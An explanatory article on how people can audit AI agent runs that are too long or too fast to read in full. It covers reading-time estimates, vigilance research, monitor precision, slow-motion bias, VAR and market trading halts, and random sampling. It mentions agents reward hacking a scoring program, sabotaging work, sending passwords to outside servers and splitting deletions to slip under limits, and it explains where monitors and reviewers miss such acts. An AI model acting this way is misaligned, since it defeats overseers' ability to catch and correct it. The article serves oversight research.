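# How people can audit AI agent runs that are too long or too fast to watch

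## Why can people not simply watch or read everything an agent does?

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a web browser, a command line or a robot body. People give agents software to fix, experiments to run and questions to research, and mostly do something else while the agent works. Auditing an agent means finding out what it did and judging whether that was acceptable. A person can audit a short task by watching the screen or reading the log. But agents now work for hours or days and leave records of millions of words, so the auditor has to choose which small part a person will see.

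Other fields have long faced this choice. Doctors read hours of video from cameras that patients swallow, airlines collect data from thousands of flights, and nuclear inspectors go through surveillance pictures in which almost nothing happens. They all had to spread limited human attention over a lot of material, and some measured how much they missed.

### One run, step by step

In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) gave an agent at ETH Zürich a fairly typical coding job, which was to train a program to classify medical images. A fixed scoring program would then grade the trained program. Such a job goes something like this. The agent reads its instructions and writes a few paragraphs of reasoning about where to begin. It lists the files in its folder, opens the scoring program, writes a training script and starts it. The script crashes. The agent reads the error message, changes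 a line and starts the script again, and this time it gets an accuracy figure. It goes on like this, trying other settings, perhaps for hours, until it declares the job finished.

A run, which some researchers call a trajectory, is everything the agent does, in order, from the start of the task to its end. The transcript is the written record of the run and contains the instructions, reasoning, actions and results. A tool call is an action on the outside world together with its result, and the chain of thought is the reasoning text the model writes before it acts. An agent can also start other agents, called sub-agents, to do parts of the task, and each adds its own part to the record. The reviewer is the person who judges what the agent did.

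The agent may have opened the scoring program to learn which measure of accuracy it should aim for, which is harmless, or to find a way to get a high score without a good classifier, which is reward hacking. The difference may be one line in one tool call out of several hundred, and the final score will not show it. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) on software for reading long transcripts, points out that a score also does not show abandoned strategies, recoveries from error or attempts to game the test. If the end product is a research paper, it may look polished and still contain invented data or references.

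So the reviewer has to go into the transcript, and even looking up a known fact there is slow. Zhao and colleagues showed eight people agent runs and asked 14 or 15 questions per run about where the time went, what files the agent produced and what it did on the command line. With a standard viewer, participants took 145 seconds per question on average and got 80% right, though one very low score pulled that accuracy figure down. With the researchers' own interface, they took 90 seconds and got 93% right. With only eight participants, the gain from the better interface could easily be larger or smaller elsewhere. The favourable conditions seem more telling. Participants knew what they were looking for and the quiz told them where in the interface to find it, while an auditor who suspects nothing in particular has neither advantage.

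### Too fast to follow, too long to read

Speed and length are separate obstacles, and a remedy for one can make the other worse.

Many agents act too fast for a person to follow live. A robot's control software may adjust its motors hundreds of times a second. A trading program can buy and sell again before a person has registered the first price, and an agent in a video game can act several times while a human player makes one decision. Agents can also write text faster than people can read it, though the gap is smaller. Marc Brysbaert's *How Many Words Do We Read per Minute?* (2019) pooled 190 studies and estimated that people silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common rule of thumb counts a token as three quarters of an English word, so a person reads about five tokens a second.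 A model that writes 50 tokens a second is more than nine times as fast as that, and one person may be responsible for a dozen such agents at once.

An agent's speed matters a great deal if a reviewer is supposed to step in before the harm is done. It matters less once the run is over, because the reviewer can replay a recording at any pace. But replaying at half speed doubles the viewing time, and viewing time is already the tighter limit.

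How scarce is a matter of simple arithmetic:

$$\text{hours of reading} = \frac{\text{tokens} \times \text{words per token}}{\text{words per minute} \times 60}$$

The worked example that Pilditch and colleagues use is an AI research run of almost 13 million tokens, or about 9.75 million words, which would take roughly 680 hours to read, or 17 forty-hour weeks. Sub-agents generated 89% of those tokens, so a reviewer who read only what the main agent wrote would skip most of the work and still need about 75 hours. Pilditch and colleagues also expect research agents to produce billions of tokens. Reading one billion would take about 52,000 hours, or 26 years of full-time work.

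Both inputs to the formula are rough. Transcripts are full of code, file paths and error messages, where a token is often much less than three quarters of a word, and 238 words a minute is how fast people read ordinary prose for its meaning, without checking whether each step was honest. But much of a transcript is repetition that a practised reader can skip. The estimate for a careful audit could be too high or too low by a factor of two or more, and the conclusion would still hold.

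For some purposes, an organisation could hire seventeen readers and finish in a week. But Pilditch and colleagues, who call the problem a "human attention bottleneck", stress that the work takes scarce subject expertise and that a reviewer has to connect events far apart in the transcript. If an agent is told not to touch a certain database and does so eleven million tokens later, the person reading that part may not notice anything wrong, because somebody else read the instructions.

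Even specialists do not read everything. METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, runs each model six times on each of its test tasks, or about 1,000 runs per model. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR uses language models and keyword searches to find runs that may contain reward hacking, staff pick out more by hand, and several people then check the selected runs. The whole evaluation still takes at least one to two weeks, although the runs alone should in theory take about a day.

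METR's measurements show that the tasks AI agents can complete are getting longer. Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. This is the length of task, measured by the time skilled people take, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about an hour, and this had been doubling about every seven months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, with the horizon doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year.

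The trend is more certain than the individual time horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's calculation to account for uncertainty about human working times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. But if the human times were wrong by as much as people differ from one another, the horizons shifted by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put the 27-hour horizon anywhere between 12 and 62 hours.

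A time horizon measures how hard a task is by how many hours it would take a person. METR warns that it is not the length of time an agent works on its own, though people often read it that way. Agents typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do, partly because they take fewer actions, so a tenfold longer horizon need not mean a tenfold longer transcript. But an agent with a longer horizon can do, say, a person's three-day job in one afternoon, and a reviewer who wanted to follow each decision at the pace of a human colleague's work would need closer to three days.

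### What happens to attention on a long watch

The 680-hour figure also depends on the reader being as alert in the last hour as in the first, which is certainly false.

Norman Mackworth tested this for the Royal Air Force, which wanted to know why radar operators missed submarines. *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948) describes a blank clock face with a single pointer that moved one small step every second. Twelve times each half hour, or about once in 150 movements, the pointer jumped two steps at once, and the observer had to press a key. A double jump was easy to see for anyone paying attention. Over a two-hour session, observers missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in every half hour after that. Most of the decline came early, so banning very long shifts is unlikely to solve the problem.

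Psychologists then argued about what declines. An observer may become less willing to report a signal, or may become worse at telling signals from the background. Raja Parasuraman (1979), in *Memory Load and Event Rate Control Sensitivity Decrements in Sustained Attention*, found the second kind of loss mainly where events come quickly and the observer has to compare each one with a standard held in memory. Reading an agent's transcript looks somewhat similar, because the reviewer compares action after action with instructions read long before. But a reader sets their own pace and can turn back, and a transcript is more interesting than a clock hand, though perhaps not by much during long stretches of package installation messages.

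People miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare, even if they aren't tired. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools in pictures that resembled X-rayed luggage, with semi-transparent objects overlapping. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. The tools were equally easy to see in all three conditions. People who rarely find anything come to expect nothing, so they give up on each picture sooner.

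Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff (2007) objected, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, that many of these misses were slips of the hand. Their volunteers had got into a rhythm of pressing "no", and most of the effect disappeared when they could take back their last answer. But an undo button does not seem to solve the problem in general. Michael Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) repeated the test with luggage-like pictures, and people still missed rare targets even when they could correct themselves. Wolfe and colleagues later found the same pattern in newly trained airport screeners, so training does not remove it either.

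In most settings, serious misconduct by agents probably occurs in fewer than one run in a hundred, and a bad run may contain only one bad tool call among hundreds. A reviewer who reads from beginning to end must therefore stay alert for a long time to catch something that rarely appears.

### The measured case: video from a swallowed camera

Capsule endoscopy is the closest thing to a field test of long, tedious review by experts with strong reasons to be careful. The patient swallows a small camera that takes pictures as it drifts through the small bowel, and a doctor later looks through them for bleeding, ulcers or tumours. *New Generation Express View* (Piccirelli, Mussetto and colleagues, 2022) reports a study at six Italian hospitals. The capsule took three pictures a second and spent almost five hours on average in the small bowel, which makes about 50,000 pictures of the small bowel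 alone.

Nobody watches these videos at the original speed. European guidelines suggest at most 10 to 12 pictures a second for the small bowel, so ordinary reading already plays the video at three to four times the recording speed. Mean reading times are usually 50 to 75 minutes. The median in the Italian study was 71 minutes, and one video took 340. Piccirelli and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which experienced readers' detection of lesions fell by 20% after the first video, which is about an hour of work.

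Doctors often save time by playing video faster. Piccirelli and colleagues write that this inevitably raises the number of significant lesions they miss to an unacceptable level. Skimming an agent's transcript probably makes reviewers miss more, too.

Careful readers miss some significant findings even at the recommended speed. In the Italian study, a second doctor read a shortened version of each video without knowing the first doctor's result, and a panel of experts settled the disagreements. The panel found that 78 of the 122 patients had a significant finding, and that the first doctor, who had watched the full video, had missed it in seven of them (9%). This miss rate is a minimum because the panel reviewed only the cases in which the two readings differed, so anything both doctors overlooked was counted as absent.

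Park, Hwang and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial intelligence that determines the clinical significance of capsule endoscopy images*, counted lesions instead of patients and got much worse results. Three professors reviewed 20 videos and agreed on a list of 860 lesions. Four experts, who had each done more than 100 capsule readings, then read the same videos in the ordinary way and found 34.3% of the lesions on average (73.0% when software had preselected the images). Four trainees found 24.7%. The trainees also took longer, about 81 minutes per video compared with 53 for the experts, so the extra time did not make up for their inexperience.

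Finding only one lesion in three probably doesn't mean the readers were negligent. One of the patients had 172 lesions on the professors' list. A doctor who has marked thirty ulcers in a patient with Crohn's disease knows the diagnosis and has little reason to mark the next hundred. Unlike in normal practice, the readers also knew nothing about the patients. Some of the gap between the 9% and 66% miss rates therefore comes from the task and the counting method, and anyone who quotes a miss rate for human reviewers should say which of the two kinds it is.

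### Detection rate, false alarms and precision

Since people cannot read everything, most methods for auditing agents filter what the reviewer sees. The filter is often a monitor, which is software, in many cases another AI model, that reads runs and scores how suspicious they are. If the score is high enough, the monitor raises a flag, a signal that a run or a moment needs a closer look. Four numbers measure how well this works, whether a monitor or a person does the reading.

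The detection rate is the share of truly bad cases that a method catches; doctors call it sensitivity. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the method wrongly flags. The base rate is how common bad cases are among all cases. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly bad, and it follows from the other three. With $d$ for the detection rate, $f$ for the false-positive rate and $b$ for the base rate,

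$$\text{precision} = \frac{d\,b}{d\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

The top of the fraction is the share of all cases that are bad and flagged. The bottom is that share plus the share of all cases that are harmless but flagged.

Suppose a monitor with a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 2% checks 10,000 runs, of which 10 are bad. It flags 9 of the bad runs and about 200 of the 9,990 harmless ones. Its precision, the share of flagged runs that are bad, is therefore a little over 4%, and the reviewer opens more than twenty flagged runs for each real case. Perfect detection would raise precision only to about 5%, while cutting the false-positive rate to 0.2% instead would raise it to 31%. When bad cases are rare, the share of the reviewer's time that is wasted depends almost entirely on the false-positive rate.

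A method can also look far more precise in a test than it will be in use because the test contained many bad cases. In the Italian capsule study, the second doctors had a detection rate of 86% and a false-positive rate of 14%, measured against the first doctors' readings. Their precision was 90% because the first doctors had found something in 59% of the patients. With the same two rates in a population where one person in a hundred is ill, precision would be about 6%. Similarly, a monitor tested on runs of which half contain planted sabotage, meaning deliberate damage by the agent to its assigned work, will probably be much less precise on ordinary runs.

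Flags also help the reviewer pay attention. In the example with 10,000 runs, the monitor raised the share of bad cases the reviewer sees from one in a thousand to one in twenty-three, and Wolfe and colleagues' volunteers missed fewer targets as targets became more common. But one in twenty-three is still rare. If the monitor flags 90% of bad runs and the reviewer, after a long row of false alarms, dismisses a quarter of those, together they catch 90% times 75%, or about 68%. A published detection rate for the monitor alone doesn't account for the cases the reviewer dismisses.

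### What the audit is for

How much a missed event matters depends on the question the audit has to answer. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) on monitoring lists mistakes, unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies among the things overseers want to detect. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, also from AISI, describe oversight as tracking what agents do while in use and understanding what happened after an incident. These are separate tasks, as is estimating how often something happens.

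Catching a single harmful act, such as an agent copying a password to an outside server, depends almost entirely on the detection rate, and also on speed if someone is to stop the act in time. Monitors that block an action before it does harm are a core approach, according to Taylor and colleagues. Repeated acts are much easier to catch. Suppose a reviewer has a 34% chance of noticing any given instance, like the experts in Park and colleagues' study. If the chances are independent, the reviewer will almost certainly notice at least one of twenty attempts at the same forbidden act, but has a two-in-three chance of missing an act that happens only once. For the same reason, a doctor can miss most of the ulcers in a bowel and still make the right diagnosis, but could easily miss a single small tumour altogether.

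Missed cases matter less when an auditor is estimating how often something happens, provided the auditor knows the miss rate. Suppose a reviewer reads 1,000 randomly chosen runs and finds reward hacking in 21 of them. If the reviewer raises no false alarms and is known from earlier tests to catch 70% of cases, the best estimate is about 30 in 1,000, and the auditor doesn't need to identify the missed cases to calculate it. The estimate becomes unreliable if the miss rate is unknown or if the runs were chosen because they looked suspicious, since reward hacking may be much more common in those runs than overall.

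When an incident has already come to light, the base rate no longer matters, because the auditor knows that something went wrong. The auditor has to explain the event by tracing it back through the transcript, as in the Hugging Face investigation, where three investigators had 1,300 long runs to go through. A reviewer can safely skip a great deal of material in this kind of audit, but a gap in the wrong place breaks the chain of events. Pilditch and colleagues give examples of how easily this happens. The instructions that a main agent gave to a sub-agent are on record, but the sub-agent may have done something else. The log shows that one agent opened a file that another had written, but a reviewer has to read what the agent did next to find out whether it used anything in the file.

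## Does slowing down the replay, or the agent, lead to better judgements?

Doctors who play capsule endoscopy video faster miss more, so going slower might help people who review agent runs. Time dilation means giving the reviewer more time per event. Slowing a recording, slowing the agent and making the agent wait for permission all do this, but they have different requirements and very different drawbacks.

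To replay a finished run slowly, a reviewer needs a recording of every screen or tool call, its result and when it happened. If the log is missing events, slowing the replay won't recover them. A slow replay delays only the reviewer, but it comes too late to prevent anything the agent did.

An operator can also slow down the agent, or the world around it, while a person watches. This is easy in a simulator, which can be paused at any moment for as long as the reviewer likes. Outside a simulator, events usually continue at normal speed. Logins expire, prices change and colleagues edit the same files. Some actions also fail at low speed, and a walking robot that takes each step at half speed may well fall over. A factory robot arm can move slowly without that problem, and the international safety standard ISO 10218 limits such arms to 250 millimetres a second while a person stands beside them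 to program them by hand. Slowing everything down also prolongs the uneventful parts of a run, and at quarter speed a ten-hour run takes forty hours.

Software can also hold an action until a person approves it. The agent works at full speed up to that point and then waits. The software has to intercept the action before it takes effect, and the person has to know enough about the task to judge it. If someone needs 20 seconds for each of 300 tool calls, approvals add 100 minutes to the run. If the agent requests approval at 1 a.m. and nobody looks until 9 a.m., that one approval adds eight hours, and the file the agent was going to change may be different by then. Holding every action also brings back the problem of rare targets, since a person who has just approved 299 harmless tool calls is less likely to notice that the next one is harmful.

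The extra time may not help people judge better. The best evidence on this comes from experiments in which people watched slowed video of other people.

### What slow motion does to perceived intent

After seeing a shooting several times in slow motion, a Philadelphia jury convicted John Lewis of killing a police officer in a doughnut shop in 2007. His lawyer argued on appeal that the replays had made a reflex look intentional. The court rejected the argument, but Chicago Booth Review's *Slow-Motion Video Makes Juries More Likely to Convict* (2016) concludes that it had merit.

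*Slow Motion Increases Perceived Intent* (2016), by Eugene Caruso, Zachary Burns and Benjamin Converse, reports four experiments with 1,610 people. Some participants watched a violent act at normal speed, and others watched the same act in slow motion. The footage came from a surveillance camera that had recorded a murder during a robbery, and from broadcasts of American football. People who watched the murder in slow motion were more likely to think that the gunman had acted intentionally. Those who watched a prohibited helmet-to-helmet tackle in slow motion thought the tackler was trying harder to hit the other player's helmet, had more of a plan to do so and had more opportunity to avoid it, according to Chicago Booth's *Viewing video in slow motion makes action appear more intentional*, a press release from Caruso's university.

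The researchers then simulated 1,000 juries of twelve people drawn from each group of viewers. Of the juries that had seen the shooting at normal speed, 39 would have agreed unanimously on first-degree murder before any discussion, compared with 150 of those that had seen it in slow motion. This fourfold difference, which made the headlines, exaggerates the effect on any one viewer because all twelve jurors have to agree. If $p$ is the share of viewers who favour first-degree murder, a jury is unanimous with probability $p^{12}$. Working backwards from 3.9% and 15.0% gives a $p$ of about 76% at normal speed and 85% in slow motion. Slow motion therefore changed the verdict of roughly one viewer in eleven, which is still a large effect for a murder verdict.

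Caruso and his colleagues also tried two ways to remove the effect, but each only reduced it. First, they told viewers how much time had really passed. Then, in four more experiments with 2,737 people, they showed viewers both speeds.

These experiments show that people judge intent differently at the two speeds, but not which judgement is more accurate, because nobody knows what the gunman or the tackler actually intended. People may underestimate intent at normal speed. But they can't be right at both speeds, and whoever chooses the playback speed can influence the verdict.

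### Do experienced referees make the same mistake?

The volunteers in the tackle experiment were ordinary people recruited online who judged a single clip. Professional referees judge fouls for a living, so slow motion might not affect their judgements.

*The impact of video speed on the decision-making process of sports officials* (Spitz, Moors and colleagues, 2018) tested 88 elite referees from five European countries. Each referee watched 60 real tackles, half at normal speed and half at a quarter of normal speed. They saw each tackle once and had ten seconds to choose between no card, a yellow card and a red card. Two former international referees had already agreed on a reference decision for each tackle.

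The referees agreed with the reference decision 63% of the time in slow motion and 61% of the time at normal speed, a difference small enough to be due to chance. But slow motion made them stricter, multiplying the odds of a more severe card by about 2.5 in the researchers' statistical model. Accuracy barely changed because the extra strictness corrected some mistakes and created others. Referees gave more red cards for fouls that deserved one, but also for fouls that deserved only a yellow. The accuracy figures alone would not have revealed this effect.

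Mather and Breivik (2020) got a different result when they tested 80 of the top 100 or so English officials in *Is the perception of intent by association football officials influenced by video playback speed?* The referee on the field had judged 20 of the 60 incidents to be ordinary fouls, 20 to be yellow-card fouls and 20 to be red-card fouls. The officials saw each incident twice, either both times at full speed, both times at quarter speed, or once at each, and decided how heavy the contact was, whether it was deliberate and which card it deserved. They called the contact deliberate in 54% of cases after two slow clips and 56% after two normal ones, which showed no general bias towards seeing intent in slow motion. But slow motion did make red-card fouls look worse and yellow-card fouls look milder.

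Mather and Breivik suggest that slow motion may therefore help officials tell moderate fouls from serious ones. This is possible, but if slow motion improved their judgement, we would expect them to agree more often with a panel of senior referees who later judged the same incidents. The officials agreed with the panel 55.4% of the time after slow clips and 55.0% after normal-speed ones.

For yellow-card fouls, the two studies contradict each other, possibly because the researchers cut the clips differently. Spitz and colleagues showed the same stretch of play at both speeds. Mather and Breivik made every clip six seconds long, so a quarter-speed clip covered only a second and a half of play around the contact, while a normal-speed clip also showed the build-up and the aftermath. Seeing the build-up may well affect whether a tackle looks deliberate. However, Spitz and colleagues never asked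 about intent and inferred it from the cards instead.

Newer experiments support the view that slow motion makes acts look more intentional, at least to ordinary viewers. *The impact of video speed on intention attribution* (Schütz, Betsch and Plessner, July 2026) reports four experiments with 81 to 104 people each. Most used animated stick figures committing fouls or assaults, and the last used real sports video. In three of the four, viewers saw steadily more intention as the video got slower. It is still unclear whether slow motion affects elite referees in the same way.

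Slow motion seems to help people see what happened. In *Slow motion bias*, Hüttner, Sperl and Schroeger (2023) showed 102 people four basketball fouls at full, half and quarter speed. Viewers spotted the foul more often in slow motion, and half speed worked about as well as quarter speed. Ratings of intent rose clearly only at quarter speed, so half speed might be a good compromise. But four clips are little evidence, and the steady trend that Schütz and colleagues found suggests that half speed also has some effect on judgements of intent. In earlier research that Spitz and colleagues review, assistant referees judged offside better when the video was slower, and referees were better at deciding whether there had been a foul, especially at corner kicks, where many players push and pull at once.

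### Why the actor seems to have had more time

Caruso and his colleagues think that slow motion makes viewers feel that the person they are watching had time to think. A punch that takes a third of a second is over before the person throwing it can reconsider. When the replay stretches it to more than a second, the person seems to have time to stop, and a viewer may conclude that they chose not to.

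Part of this could be a misjudgement of speed. People are bad at estimating how much a video has been slowed down, so a viewer who sees a four-second throw stretched to sixteen seconds may guess that it really took six. People also adapt to slow motion. Mather and Breivik describe earlier experiments in which, after people had watched it for a while, slow movement began to look normal and real-time movement looked up to 30% too fast.

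That doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. *Time and video speed perception* (Steinhof, Schroeger and colleagues, 2025), a review of the research, reports that telling viewers the playback speed corrects their estimates of how many seconds an action lasted but does not stop them seeing more intent in slow motion. Hüttner and colleagues showed the playback speed in a corner of the screen to about half of their viewers. These viewers gave somewhat lower ratings of intent overall, but slowing the video raised their ratings just as much as it raised the other viewers'.

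Hüttner and colleagues also asked how much time the player seemed to have had to plan the foul. The more time viewers felt he had, the more intentional they tended to rate the foul, with a correlation of 0.57, but their estimates in seconds had no clear relation to intent. So people may know how long something took and still feel that it took longer. However, the correlation could partly come from viewers answering the two questions one after the other. Spitz and colleagues mention another possibility, that slow motion draws attention to different details, such as a raised boot. In either case, a caption with the correct time is not enough to protect against the effect of slow motion.

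### How football uses both speeds

The International Football Association Board (IFAB), which writes the laws of the game, has had to turn this mixed evidence into a procedure, the *Video Assistant Referee (VAR) protocol*. A video assistant referee sits in a separate room with replays from many cameras, while the referee on the field has to make every decision as if there were no video. The assistant then automatically checks every goal, penalty decision, red card and possible case of mistaken identity, including incidents where the referee may have wrongly failed to act. Usually nobody on the field notices these checks.

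If the video assistant referee finds a probable "clear and obvious error" or "serious missed incident", they tell the referee, who can accept the information or watch the replay on a screen beside the pitch. Only the referee can change the decision. IFAB sets no time limit for the review because it considers accuracy more important than speed.

The "clear and obvious" threshold means the assistant does not decide the case from scratch. If slow motion makes a borderline tackle look slightly worse than it was, the original yellow card should still stand. This probably limits the harm from slow-motion bias but also leaves many slightly wrong decisions in place.

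IFAB also tells officials which speed to use. In general, they use slow motion for facts, such as where a player was standing, whether the ball was out or where one player touched another, and normal speed for the intensity of a foul. For handball, they use slow motion to find the point of contact and normal speed to decide whether it was an offence. Spitz and colleagues recommend much the same division, whereas Mather and Breivik think IFAB could relax it. Officials who have seen the slow version can't forget it when they judge intensity, but in Mather and Breivik's experiment the order of the two speeds had little effect on perceived intent or on the card. The contact did look heavier when the slow clip came first.

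Offside decisions increasingly rely on automated measurement. IFAB defines semi-automated offside technology as a system that immediately sends information about offside positions to the video assistant and, in an advanced version, to the assistant referees. At the 2022 World Cup, cameras under the stadium roof tracked up to 29 points on each player's body 50 times a second, and a sensor in the ball registered its movement 500 times a second. People no longer had to find the right frame by hand, but they still had to decide whether a player in an offside position had interfered with play.

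*Video assistant referees (VAR)* (Spitz, Wagemans and colleagues, 2021) provides the best overall figures, from 2,195 football matches in 13 countries. Video assistants made 9,732 checks, or between four and five per match. Referees' original decisions were correct in 92.1% of cases, and decisions after video review were correct in 98.3%, so the procedure removed almost four out of five errors. A typical check took 22 seconds, and a review at the screen took about a minute.

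Referees with video are right 98% of the time, but elite referees in the experiments agreed with an expert panel on only 55 to 63% of decisions. The 98% includes many easy cases and questions of fact, whereas the experiments used difficult fouls that the referees had to sort into exact categories. For a foul, "correct" also only means that other experts agree. The 98% figure shows that a short, targeted check can work very well, but it doesn't separate the effect of slow motion from those of extra camera angles, a second official and a second look.

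In 2026, IFAB widened the list of incidents that the video assistant may check. According to IFAB's *Circular no. 32* (2026), the list now includes a red card that results from a clearly wrong second yellow card, and a card given to a player when someone else, even from the other team, committed the offence. Competitions may also allow checks of clearly wrong corner kicks, but IFAB's *Law changes 2026/27* (2026) permits these only if the referee can change the decision immediately, without holding up play. IFAB puts speed first in this case, presumably because a wrong corner does much less damage than a wrong penalty. The changes took effect on 1 July, but the World Cup in June was the first major tournament to use them, according to Daily Dispatch's *Changes to laws of the game come into effect at 2026 World Cup* (2026). IFAB's members also agreed to review the whole protocol after ten years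 of use, to see whether it could be fairer and more efficient.

### What carries over to agents

Nobody seems to have repeated the slow-motion experiments with recordings of AI agents, so any lesson for agents has to be inferred from experiments that used footage of footballers and gunmen.

Slow replay is probably also good for establishing facts about agent runs. If an agent clicks through a website faster than a person can follow, a slow replay can show whether a warning appeared before or after the click, and which of two similar buttons the agent pressed. For a robot arm, it can show whether the cup was already slipping when the gripper closed. As with offside, many of these facts can be established without a person watching if the log contains exact times.

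Judging why the agent did something is harder. In the coding job where the agent opened the scoring program, a reviewer who reads the transcript slowly can establish which lines the agent displayed and whether it changed any, but perhaps not why it looked. The more time the reviewer spends on that one tool call, the more deliberate it may seem.

In a sense, people already read transcripts in slow motion, at perhaps a ninth of the speed at which the model wrote them. The referees in the experiments watched tackles at a quarter of normal speed. Text has no visible movement, so the bias may not arise in the same way, or at all. But a reviewer who has spent three minutes on a decision could easily feel that the agent spent three minutes on it too.

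Someone who fires a gun half a second after being startled can't have thought about it for long, but a reviewer can infer much less from the time between an agent's actions. In six seconds, a model that writes 50 tokens a second can produce 300 tokens of reasoning, which would take a person about a minute to read and much longer to compose. The same model may then do nothing for forty minutes while a training script runs. Identical reasoning also takes longer when the server is busy. A reviewer therefore can't tell from the length of a gap alone whether the agent thought before acting.

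Auditors would do better to look at what and how much the agent wrote between learning something and acting on it. Jurors don't have this kind of evidence about a gunman. It isn't conclusive, because a model also computes things it doesn't write down, and its written reasoning can leave out what led to the action.

IFAB's advice to judge intensity at normal speed doesn't apply well to agents either. Referees have spent years watching people run, fall and change direction at normal speed, so they have a feel for how fast these movements are. Nobody has a comparable feel for agents, whose speed depends largely on the hardware. Rerunning the task may be more informative than replaying the recording. If the agent opens the scoring program in most runs when the program contains a loophole, and rarely when it doesn't, that is better evidence of why the agent opens it than another look at the original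 tool call.

### Slowing the system itself

A slow replay can't stop an agent that is doing damage now. Stock markets have long used automatic pauses, and the flash crash of 6 May 2010 is an instructive case. Two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, reconstructed it in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

One afternoon, when the market was already unsettled, a large investor started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program set its pace by the trading volume in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and soon began passing them back and forth among themselves. This raised the volume, so the selling program sold faster.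 In one 14-second period, the high-frequency traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. Then the exchange's software paused trading in these contracts for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to recover.

One recovery doesn't prove that the pause caused it, though the timing is striking. Nobody could have understood the situation during the five-second pause, since regulators took almost five months to explain it. The pause seems to have worked by interrupting a loop between programs and giving buyers time to return. Pausing a group of agents might help an operator in the same way, long before anyone has read the transcripts.

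However, pausing one part of a connected system does not necessarily protect the rest. While the futures recovered, many individual shares kept falling, and some briefly traded for a penny. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in certain shares under its own rules, but other exchanges continued at full speed. Regulators responded with pauses for individual shares that applied on all US exchanges at once. Since 2013, US exchanges have not allowed most shares to trade outside a band around their recent average price. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes.

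Pauses can also do harm. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges halted trading almost 1,300 times, which made it hard to price funds that held the halted shares. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that stopped all share trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The rule closed the market twice in the first four trading days, the second time less than half an hour after opening. The authorities then suspended the rule. Many observers thought that investors had rushed to sell before the halt could trap them. Agents might also react to an approaching limit, for instance by splitting a large deletion into smaller ones, even if they are only trying to finish the task.

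Under the market rules, trading runs at full speed, with nobody approving individual trades, until a number crosses a limit, so delays are rare. This approach seems worth copying for agents. An operator could pause an agent that deletes more than a certain number of files a minute or spends more than its budget. Such limits would not catch a single harmful act that left these numbers in their normal range.

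One objection to slowing agents down is that people use them for their speed. An agent that defends a network against an automated attack would be useless at human pace. A company that slows its own agents may also fall behind competitors that don't, whereas a trading halt applies to everyone in the market.

How much slowing an agent delays the work depends on what the company slows down. Suppose an agent does 24 hours of human work in three hours, with 300 tool calls. At quarter speed, the run takes twelve hours, and most of the time advantage is gone. If a person approves every tool call and needs 20 seconds for each, the run takes four hours and forty minutes, still about five times as fast as a human doing the work. But a new request arrives about 36 seconds after each answer, so the approver can do little else during the run. If only the ten actions hardest to undo need approval, and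 someone is there to answer, the delay is a little over three minutes.

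## What can a random sample of moments or runs reveal?

The simplest way to read less of an agent's transcripts is to pick some runs, or some moments within a run, at random and judge the rest by them. Random selection lets an auditor calculate in advance how much the sample is likely to miss, which is hard to do with any other selection method.

### How many checks it takes to find something

If a share $f$ of all runs is bad, a randomly chosen run is fine with probability $1-f$, and $n$ such runs are all fine with probability $(1-f)^n$. The chance of finding at least one bad run is therefore

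$$P = 1-(1-f)^n$$

If one run in ten is bad, checking 29 random runs gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad run. If one in a hundred is bad, the same chance requires about 300 checks, and if one in 10,000 is bad, about 30,000. At ten minutes per run, which is very little for a long one, 30,000 checks would take 5,000 hours, or two and a half years of full-time work.

The formula applies to a very large or endless supply of runs. If there are exactly $N$ items and one of them is bad, reading $n$ of them at random finds it with probability $n/N$. A reviewer who reads 50 of the 554 tool calls in a run has a 9% chance of finding the one bad call, and would have to read 527 of them for a 95% chance. But if 20 of the 554 calls were bad, 50 random calls would include at least one bad call about 85% of the time.

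These figures also assume that the reviewer recognises a bad item when they read it. If they notice only 70% of the bad runs they read, the 30,000 checks rise to about 43,000. Single tool calls, such as the one that opened the scoring program, are particularly hard to judge on their own. If the reviewer also reads the five calls before and the five after each of the 50 sampled calls, they read about two thirds of the run. Sampling moments therefore works best for acts that look wrong on their own, such as sending a password to an outside server. Sampling whole runs is probably better for acts that can only be judged in context.

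### What a clean sample proves

Suppose a reviewer checks 300 random runs and finds nothing wrong. If 1% of runs were bad, a sample of 300 would be clean only about 5% of the time, so the true rate is probably below 1%. By the rule of three, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval after $n$ clean checks is about $3/n$. If a fraction $f$ of runs is bad, the chance of $n$ clean checks is $(1-f)^n$, and setting this to 0.05 gives $f \approx 3/n$ when $f$ is small.

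A rate just below 1% could still mean almost 100 bad runs in 10,000. If the reviewer notices only 70% of bad runs, the limit rises to 1.4%. The rule holds only if every run had the same chance of selection. Three hundred clean runs are much weaker evidence if somebody picked them because they were short or because their logs were still available.

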